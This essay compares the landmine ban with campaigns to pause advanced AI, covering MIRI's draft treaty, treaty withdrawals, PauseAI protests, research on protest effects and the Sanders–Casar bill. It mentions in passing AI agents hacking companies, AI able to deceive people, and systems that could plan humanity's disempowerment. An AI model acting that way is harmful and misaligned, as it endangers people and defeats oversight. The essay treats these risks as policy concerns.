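Most of the draft's precedents, which MIRI's *Summary* goes through article by article, come from nuclear and chemical arms control. The statement of purpose follows the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The rules for gathering chips into known places draw on START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and the monitoring of chip factories draws partly on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspections at short notice come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI does not list the Mine Ban Treaty among its main sources.

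The drafters did borrow one idea from humanitarian disarmament. They cite the protocol on blinding lasers as evidence that states can prohibit a dangerous technology before it exists on any scale. But they consider its wording too weak, because it does not prohibit testing such a weapon or building one by accident. An AI company might create superintelligence without knowing beforehand that it would, so the draft also forbids work that brings superintelligence materially closer.

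Scher admits that the nuclear precedents fit AI imperfectly. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. The abilities that make an AI system dangerous are largely the same ones that make it useful. Governments already feared nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but many do not yet fear AI. He claims only that states have done similar things before, so nobody should dismiss a treaty as unthinkable.

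### Enforcement

The Mine Ban Treaty has no intrusive inspections, so its members rely mainly on reporting and embarrassment to enforce compliance. Under MIRI's draft agreement, states would assume that others might cheat. They would each use their own satellites and intelligence services to look for hidden data centres, and would protect whistleblowers who reported them.

The draft also sets out how members would treat countries that never sign. Members would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make chips. If a country still seemed to be trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets and, as a last resort, attack the facility with cyber or military force. They would have to explain their reasons in public, limit the harm to others and stop once the work stopped. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the American strike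 on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. No one expects members of the Mine Ban Treaty to use force against countries that make mines.

The consequences would be less clear if one of the two founders cheated. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, as Russia has blocked texts in the CCW. Each founder would be deterred mainly by the risk that the other might find out and restart its own programme, or do something worse. American and Soviet arms control worked in roughly this way, because each side could monitor the other and respond to violations with similar steps.

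### Why one defector could be enough

The case for starting with the great powers depends mostly on how much harm a single violation could do. A mine ban still prevents most injuries if most armies keep it. But MIRI thinks a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, including the citizens of every country that kept a ban on building one. Scher and colleagues write that this "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

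Suppose ten countries could build superintelligence, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so over the next decade despite a treaty. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is only about 60 per cent. If the same countries gave up mines with the same reliability, they could expect to prevent about 95 per cent of the injuries. Adding a hundred members that can't build superintelligence would not change the 60 per cent.

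This argument depends on MIRI's view of the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is alarming, but most respondents evidently did not think catastrophe was nearly certain. Many other harms also depend on how much capable AI there is and who uses it, so a partial halt might reduce cyberattacks or mass surveillance even if one country ignored it.

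Even a two-year halt would have some value if safety researchers could use the time well. And as long as the most capable systems still need enormous data centres, only a few countries could defect. That makes the problem smaller than if anyone could, although the United States and China still matter most.

The MIRI researchers also respond to the fear of defectors, arguing on If Anyone Builds It that leaders who truly understood the danger would not want to defect, because they and their children would die as well. They add that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them. But this example counts against their argument, because North Korea did build the weapons, and in MIRI's view building superintelligence would itself be the disaster.

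They concede that a leader might gamble if AI seemed to offer a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A government that believed those odds would also be hard to persuade to sign. So a great-power agreement needs its two founders to be much more frightened of AI than they are now. If they were, the agreement might need less enforcement than the draft provides.

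### Can a treaty bind states that never joined?

People who want willing states to go first can reply that treaties also influence outsiders. Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, argues this about the Mine Ban Treaty. He thinks treaties work partly by changing what governments expect of one another, which puts pressure on members and non-members alike. Many theorists of international relations doubt that a treaty can achieve much without the most powerful states, because those states normally do the enforcing. Bower chose mines as a hard case for his theory, and found that members had changed their behaviour widely and that outsiders, including the United States, had too.

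American policy largely bears him out. The United States never joined the treaty, but it showed a lot of restraint without being legally obliged to. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that it produced no new anti-personnel mines in the years that followed and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It transferred none to other countries until 2024, and it paid for more mine clearance than any other government.

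Pressure from the treaty may not fully explain American restraint on landmines. Congress banned mine exports five years before the treaty. The United States also fought most of its later wars far from home and with control of the air, so it had little use for minefields. In Korea, where it expected to defend a fixed border, it kept the option of using mines.

Successive presidents moved American landmine policy back and forth. President Biden tightened it in 2022, then announced in November and December 2024 that he would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception". On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded Biden's 2022 policy. He ordered a new one that would let commanders anywhere in the world use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time but which the Mine Ban Treaty also prohibits.

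Bower was therefore right that a treaty could influence a great power that rejected it, but the influence did not last once a government wanted the weapon more. The quarter-century of American restraint on mines was still worth having. A pause on AI that held for years and then ended might also have been useful if researchers had solved the safety problems in the meantime; otherwise, it would have only delayed the danger.

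### The treaty's record

The Mine Ban Treaty still has most of the world in it. Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual report, counted 166 members, or 85 per cent of all countries. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gave the figure as 162 the following November, after five countries had left and Lebanon had joined. By 2025, 31 members had finished clearing their land of anti-personnel mines. Deminers cleared another 163 square kilometres that year and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). (MAG is the Mines Advisory Group.)

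The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor found new use of landmines by five governments. Four of them, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, have never joined the treaty, but the fifth, Ukraine, is a member. Armed groups also laid mines in a dozen countries, including Colombia and Togo.

Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), and about 84 per cent of all the casualties were civilians. The total does not directly measure how well states keep the treaty, because it includes casualties from old shells and mines laid long ago. It is also hard to compare with the 26,000 victims a year that campaigners cited in the 1990s, because that figure was a rough estimate.

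Half of the world's casualties were in two countries that have not joined the treaty, Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602). In Myanmar, the army and its opponents both use mines widely. In Syria, many of the victims were people going home after the fall of the Assad government. These failures are terrible, but a mine in Myanmar does not endanger a farmer in Mozambique whose fields deminers have cleared, so the treaty can fail in one place and still protect people in another. MIRI believes that if a ban on superintelligence failed in one place, people everywhere would be in danger.

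### Five members leave

For a quarter of a century the treaty's critics pointed mainly to the countries outside it, but in 2025 five members decided to leave. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), the three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each exit took effect six months later, so the last became final on 20 February 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of departures from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

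All five blamed Russia, which had used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. The four defence ministers said their countries should be able to use "every necessary measure" to defend themselves. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* adds that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend its NATO allies. Small countries that doubt a stronger ally will defend them will naturally reconsider weapons they can make themselves.

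They also had a legal reason to hurry, because a member at war can't withdraw until the war is over. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief from an Estonian defence institute, Delval and Rogers (2026) argue that the five left while they still lawfully could, having seen what happened to Ukraine. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. Delval and Rogers find that argument hard to sustain, because the treaty's purpose is to restrain armies in wartime. The other members formally rejected the suspension in December, but Landmine Monitor still found that Ukraine was using mines.

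The war has also weakened the military case against mines. In 2023 Russian minefields, combined with trenches and artillery, helped blunt Ukraine's counter-offensive. Delval and Rogers take this as proof that mines remain useful to a defender. Their discussion also covers anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned, so it doesn't show how much anti-personnel mines contributed. But ministers facing Russia had less reason than ministers in the 1990s to believe they could do without anti-personnel mines.

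### How campaigners responded

Campaigners used many of the methods that had worked in the 1990s. In June 2025 Tun Channareth, a Cambodian mine survivor who accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on the ICBL's behalf, delivered an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates to the treaty's president. Human Rights Watch said in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. In INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, several campaigns jointly called mines indiscriminate and of "limited military utility", and warned that the withdrawals threatened decades of progress on disarmament.

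At least 22 member states, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General also spoke up about the withdrawals. But governments were gentler with the departing states than they had been with the treaty's opponents in the 1990s. Canada regretted the withdrawals and blamed them on Russia. The final report of the members' annual meeting in December 2025 expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

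None of the five countries reversed its decision to leave the treaty. On the day the Baltic exits took effect, MAG acknowledged the region's "legitimate fears" and asked the three countries to keep respecting the treaty's norms as non-members. The Baltic states say they would lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting breaks out, and all five countries have promised to obey the laws of war. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines.

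### Bans under military threat

The treaty survived the military threat. The five gave notice, waited the required six months and gave their reasons, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning suggests that they still recognised the norm. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, and no country outside the region left. But the states that left were the ones with the most reason to want mines, and they did so despite the stigma and the opposition of a hundred Nobel laureates.

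Stigma alone may not be enough to sustain a pause, because governments may come to see advanced AI as a matter of survival, as Finland sees its border. A state that left an AI treaty could give a frightened rival a reason to leave too. MIRI's proposal would require 12 months' notice, during which the other members could make sure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. But the Mine Ban Treaty's ban on wartime withdrawal encouraged nervous members to leave early, and a government that expected to lose its chips might well prefer to cheat without giving notice.

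The withdrawals do support one part of MIRI's case. Russia, the country that the five withdrawing states feared, had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. A treaty that binds the weaker side but not its most dangerous neighbour will be under strain. A pause that covered Britain and Canada but not the United States or China would have a similar weakness, though Britain and Canada would have less to give up.

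Agreements that include the great powers can fail too. The 1987 missile treaty that MIRI uses as a precedent ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It also reports that the 2026 review conference of the non-proliferation treaty ended without an agreed document, and that negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft. MIRI's model depends on arms-control diplomacy, which the great powers have nearly stopped practising.

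### Could early norms prepare a later deal?

Supporters of a treaty begun by willing states can argue that, even if it would not be enough by itself, it would prepare governments, experts and the public for a later agreement between the great powers. The history of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty gives them some support. Ireland began pressing for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the treaty that opened for signature in 1968. They had their own strong reasons to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but Ireland, a small neutral state, had helped to get the idea considered.

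Shaw and colleagues also argue for acting early, because armies and companies find it much harder to give up a technology once they have built it into their systems. In April 2026 they brought together more than a hundred experts from governments, universities and AI companies in California to discuss limits on how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. Several states and leading AI companies have endorsed continuing these talks. The participants were not discussing a pause, and Shaw and colleagues think AI is poorly suited to treaties that limit things inspectors can count. Their method could still produce shared standards that a later treaty might use.

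MIRI expects its agreement to develop in stages. It imagines the United States and China starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would track chips at home, then open secure lines of communication and warn each other before large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. Middle powers could work on many of the early steps without waiting, especially verification methods. The main disagreement is therefore about where willing states should direct their effort. Shared inspection methods that the United States and China could later adopt would help MIRI's plan more than a treaty among the willing states.

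The choice may depend on how much time is left. The Irish route took ten years from first proposal to treaty. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. If those forecasts are roughly right, a norm that spreads as slowly as the nuclear one could arrive too late, and campaigners would do better to focus on Washington and Beijing now. If dangerous systems are decades away, or if a halt in only some countries would still prevent a good deal of harm, starting with willing states looks much more sensible.

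The other uncertainty is what would persuade the two great powers to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their plan. They hope that a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the risks will change this. None of those requires a treaty among smaller states, though such a treaty might make leaders take the subject more seriously.

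Advance notice of large training runs would be a fair test of the two approaches, because it is a modest step that could come from either. If middle powers adopted it first and the United States or China then followed, to the disadvantage of its own companies, that would be good evidence that norms set by outsiders can influence the great powers. If the two governments agreed to it only after an accident, or in private talks that no other state had influenced, MIRI would have the better case for starting with them.

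## The case for mass protest at home

Neither kind of treaty can stop the most capable systems unless the US government supports it, and so far it doesn't. Some campaigners conclude that the pressure has to come from voters in the countries that host the leading AI companies. Their models are the movements against nuclear weapons and genetically modified (GM) crops, which changed their own governments' policies first and international rules later, if at all.

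The ICBL's professional organisations mainly lobbied diplomats and did not depend on mass protest. If they could persuade a foreign minister, a country might ban mines even though few of its voters had thought about them. A pause would be a much bigger sacrifice for the United States, which would be giving up its lead in a valuable industry. Advocates of mass protest think politicians will accept that only if they could lose their seats by ignoring the issue.

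PauseAI UK imagines two ways it could succeed. In the first, 10,000 committed volunteers contact politicians so persistently that nobody can work on AI policy without hearing from them. This approach is modeled on the American sugar lobby. In the second, an AI accident frightens the country, a million people march through Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause.

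Neither plan would work in China, where the government does not tolerate independent protest movements on this scale. The campaigns against nuclear weapons had the same problem with the Soviet Union. Western protesters could push their own leaders to negotiate, but Soviet leaders needed their own reasons to agree.

### Six cases of restraint

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined several AI protests, examined this history in two studies during a 2023 summer programme run by the Existential Risk Alliance. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had just argued in a book that societies almost never manage to hold back general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Harrison thought this was the wrong comparison, because individual tinkerers had developed many of those technologies. He thought it would be better to compare AI with a technology that had powerful companies or governments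 behind it and opponents who feared a disaster.

Harrison found six such technologies, spent two to five hours reading about most of them, and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome. "Protest" here includes open letters and boycotts as well as marches.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's tougher climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
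| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British experiment on reflecting sunlight | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its Soviet nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
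| The arms treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

For example, if the chance of a European GM moratorium would have been 20 per cent without protests, Harrison's range implies that the protests raised it to 50–70 per cent.

Harrison knew the GM case best, having researched it for 70 to 80 hours and surveyed six historians. In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. GM crops had arrived in 1996, in the middle of the scare over mad cow disease, and the public learned of Dolly the cloned sheep the following February. Neither involved GM food, but activists who had been organising since the 1980s were ready to use the alarm. Several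 governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, the big British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and in June 1999 five countries refused to approve any more GM crops.

The protests were small, and Harrison found none that drew tens of thousands of people. But the activists had allies in power, including Green parties in the French and German governments, and European rules let a few countries hold up decisions for the others.

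The moratorium did not stop the technology. In 2018 farmers in the United States grew more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with less than 0.1 million in Europe. Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food could be satisfied with that, but an AI pause confined to Europe would have the same gap as any treaty that the great powers haven't joined.

The nuclear freeze campaign is a closer match, because it took place in a country that had the weapons. In the early 1980s it called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and nine states passed referendums in favour of a freeze. Reagan had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he began telling the protesters that he was on their side. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control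 remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Four years later, the two countries signed the missile treaty that MIRI uses as a precedent.

So protest at home might help bring about the great-power agreement that MIRI wants. But even Harrison, a sympathetic researcher, thinks protest has influenced governments at home more than it has influenced treaties. Harrison's estimate is 20–40 points for Reagan's change of position and 5–15 for the treaties, and the figures for CFCs are also lower for international rules than for national bans.

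### What the estimates are worth

Harrison calls these ranges confidence intervals, but they are one person's judgements, not drawn from a statistical sample. Harrison first calculated the effect of protests by subtracting the chance of success without them from 100 per cent. A reader pointed out that success was not certain just because it happened. Harrison then redefined the effect as the difference between the chances of success with and without protests, which means guessing two numbers instead of one.

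The ranges are still useful for comparing cases. Harvard's advisers put the SCoPEx test on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, published a letter against it. Sweden had good reasons besides protest not to build a nuclear bomb, including the cost and the risk of being drawn into a war. Most people who looked at both cases would probably agree that protest mattered more in the SCoPEx decision.

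But the ranges don't show how often protest succeeds, so a new movement can't use them to estimate its chances. Harrison looked for technologies that had both faced protest movements and been restrained, which means the table leaves out movements that achieved nothing.

### The railway objection

Another reader told Harrison that AI was more like the railways than like any of these technologies. The reader argued that none of the industries in the table had been willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments had not considered any of the technologies uniquely important to their ability to compete.

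Harrison replied that this claim was too strong. Extending the lives of Germany's nuclear plants would have earned energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, and some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons vital to the country's security. In the United States, biotechnology firms spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. In 2023, Harrison doubted that AI companies were spending as much.

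That last comparison is now badly out of date. By spring 2026, Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by AI executives and investors, claimed to have raised $140 million by itself, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Campaign funds differ from lobbying budgets, but the industry can clearly afford to fight.

Harrison's highest estimate is also less encouraging than it first appears. The protest group Extinction Rebellion probably helped bring forward Britain's promise of net zero emissions, but the deadline was 2050, so the government could leave most of the cost to its successors. PauseAI, by contrast, wants companies to stop work they are doing now.

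None of this makes protest pointless, and Harrison never claimed that it would soon produce a pause. According to the studies, protests could make the public take the risk more seriously, but a pause was unlikely in the short run, mainly because the movement had almost no political allies.

### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Two people came, including Joseph Miller, now the group's director, who described the protest in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Two years later, the group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people.

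A few activists took the more drastic step of going on hunger strike. In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop its work. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, began another outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet soon joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after about a month. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. The strikes brought press coverage, but no company stopped its work.

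On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in King's Cross, London. PauseAI UK called the march the largest protest ever held purely about AI risks. About half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with the harm AI already does.

Trazzi then organised Stop the AI Race in San Francisco, on a Saturday in March. Transformer estimated the crowd outside Anthropic's office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and described them as mostly earnest white men. A second rally under the same name, outside a technology conference on 17 September, drew about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In October, activists gathered at OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest (KQED, 2026, *'Freeze AI Now'*).

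PauseAI UK also grew suddenly in September. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had written that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the news had reported that AI agents were hacking companies. An Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that protesters took this warning to Downing Street. Foot writes that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. Miller said the message had suddenly made sense to people.

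On 21 November about a thousand people, most of them young, marched from the BBC to Downing Street to ask for a treaty to pause the training of the most advanced AI models. One marcher compared the proposal to the ban on CFCs, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through central London (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). In Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the organisers asked for regulation and democratic oversight of AI but did not mention a pause.

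PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and the November march was slightly ahead of that trend. If the trend continued, the movement would need nearly six more years, until about 2032, to bring out the million people it imagines. Some of the forecasts that MIRI cites have AI already doing AI research by then. PauseAI UK expects a serious accident to speed up growth, and September's recruitment gives some support to that idea. But those recruits came because insiders had spoken out and AI systems had misbehaved. The protest group helped by already existing, with a name people could find, much as the anti-GM groups did when mad cow disease struck.

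The largest crowds are also in Britain, whose government has less control over AI than the American one. Britain hosts Google DeepMind's headquarters, but its parent company is American, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic. If voters must press the governments with the most control over AI, a turnout of a few dozen people in San Francisco should worry the movement more than a thousand in London should encourage it.

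### Money and results

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. The global organisation paid for everything until the middle of 2026, when the British branch had to start raising its own money. It raised only about £5,000 in the weeks after its appeal. The September surge may have helped, but for most of its existence the group has had less money than a small charity that runs one mine-clearance team.

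PauseAI has gained a fair amount from this. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches. In February 2026, it held a conference in the European Parliament, where the speakers included Brando Benifei, who played a leading part in writing the EU's AI Act.

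The group points out that Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have contributed, since companies dislike public complaints from legislators. But other people had criticised Google too, and it might have given access anyway. Early testing is also much less than a pause, because Google still trained and released the model.

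Most of these results came from letters, briefings and meetings, methods familiar to the ICBL, rather than from large protests. PauseAI UK says each event helps bring people to the next, as when people at a conference sign up for a march. That makes it hard to separate what the crowds achieved from what a few persistent organisers did.

### Do radicals help moderates?

As a movement grows, its leaders lose control over what people do in its name. Radicals' actions can raise or lower support for the movement's moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found that outside donors gave more to moderate American civil rights organisations in the 1960s as militants became prominent. But much else changed in those years, so the militants may not have been the reason.

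Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect directly in 2022, in two online experiments with about 2,800 people. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group, both in the animal rights movement or both in the climate movement. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderates more. The description of the moderates stayed the same, so they evidently looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

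A survey in Britain found something similar in real life. Markus Ostarek and colleagues questioned people before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by only two or three percentage points, and the survey can't rule out other causes.

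However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme tactics reduced support for the movement that used them. The two results are compatible if the public can tell the factions apart. Moderates may then gain support, but they will probably lose it if people see only one group.

The pause movement faced this problem early on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his bag that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of AI causing human extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years.

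PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". This was the right thing to say, and the experiments suggest it was also prudent, because moderates benefit only if the public sees them as separate from radicals. The chat messages made that separation harder to see. Anyone can join a public server, but opponents can still link PauseAI to the suspect just by mentioning that the suspect was on it.

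The experiments do not show that the attack helped. They measured what people thought of a group soon after reading about it, and most of them involved movements that the public already knew well. PauseAI was much less familiar, so many people may have first heard of it in connection with a firebomb. Nobody seems to have measured support for PauseAI before and after the attack. The surge in September shows that the attack did not ruin the movement, but so much else had happened by then that the surge shows little more about the attack's effect.

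Public opinion is only part of the danger. Harrison had warned that confrontation could alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies, and those people were the source of the September warnings. They have less reason to speak up for a movement if they think its followers might come to their homes. (Whether campaigners should condemn AI researchers morally is a related question, but a separate one.)

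Transformer found many people outside the industry cheering the attack online, often under their own names, while AI safety groups condemned it. Transformer argues that a well-organised mass movement would give angry people something better to do. This is plausible, given that the climate movement grew very large without regular attacks on oil executives, but it is hard to test.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

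The political allies that Harrison could not find in 2023 have begun to appear. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published the bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it.

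Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is broader than the usual definition of superintelligence, and a company's lawyers could argue for years about which existing models already meet it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also prohibits some capabilities considered warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

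The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls. Casar said some critics, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Sanders compared the task to Reagan's negotiations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Admirers of the freeze movement hope for roughly the same sequence.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump told the UN that week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Even some people who share the sponsors' fears did not fully support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said it preferred "a more measured approach".

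Pause campaigners can claim some credit for the bill, but probably little of it for their protests. In February 2026 Sanders visited MIRI's offices and met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the researchers who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest the following month. The February meeting is the clearest link between the movement and the bill, but it was a private conversation between a senator and two experts, much like the meetings at which the ICBL won over diplomats. The supporters Cappelletti quotes work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sanders says he is listening to experts and industry leaders, and he was attacking the power of billionaires long before anyone protested against AI.

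The effect of the marches in Britain is just as hard to find. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) appeared ten days after the thousand marchers reached his door. But the MPs and peers who wrote to him in September had already asked for an international agreement, so the march was at most one influence among several.

### Polls and data centres

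Voters worry about AI much more than Congress's record suggests. In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, and Gallup found that 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and people who believe AI might kill them can still care more about their jobs and electricity bills. In a 2025 survey that Transformer cites, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

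They acted on some of those concerns on 3 November 2026. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a proposed review of large developments. (Giella's figure of 46 out of 47 matches the total once six votes from earlier in the year are included.)

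Half of the 40 results were outright bans, partial bans or six-month moratoriums. Nine were non-binding, and most of the rest concerned zoning, local approval or money. The issue was contentious enough in these places to reach the ballot, so they do not represent the whole country. Still, a poll the month before found that 71 per cent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

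Pause groups can take very little credit for these votes. The voters' reported concerns don't depend on how capable the AI in the data centres is. Trapnell lists them as water, electricity, noise, land and pressure on the local grid. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, gives much the same reasons and adds local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to Black environmental organisers who had been fighting such projects for years.

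Sanders nevertheless told the Senate that the votes were an "unmistakable message" to Congress, and used them to argue for pausing advanced AI. He may be right that they make it safer for politicians to oppose the industry. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement will settle on measures that attract supporters and lose sight of the risk of extinction. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that the people who take part will shape it. It is unclear whether people with such different worries, let alone unions and churches, can stay in one coalition.

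The data-centre votes provide some evidence for both of them. They are the largest public revolt against the AI industry so far, and politicians have noticed. But a town that wants less noise and cheaper electricity is satisfied if the company builds somewhere else, and the company can train the same model there.

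## Whether general AI can be stigmatised like a weapon

The main argument against using weapons bans as a model is that more than a billion people use general AI, whereas almost no civilian ever wanted a landmine. The companies that sell general AI take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and their customers use it to write software, study, translate letters and look up symptoms. Many of the Americans who voted against data centres in November 2026 probably use AI themselves, at work or on their phones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to stigmatise it.

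### Landmines and chatbots

The simplest anti-personnel mines cost about three dollars, according to *Humanitarian Arms Control I* (Petrova, 2025), a course unit on the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Mines mostly helped one group of people and maimed another, so a surgeon in Phnom Penh had no reason to defend them. AI often helps and threatens the same person. A translator who expects to lose her job to AI may use it every day to work faster.

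Mines also do one recognisable kind of damage. AI can contribute to fraud, job losses, bad medical advice or a cyberattack, but these all have other causes too, and examining a victim can't show that AI was involved. The extinction that pause campaigners fear most has not happened, so they have no photographs of it to show the public.

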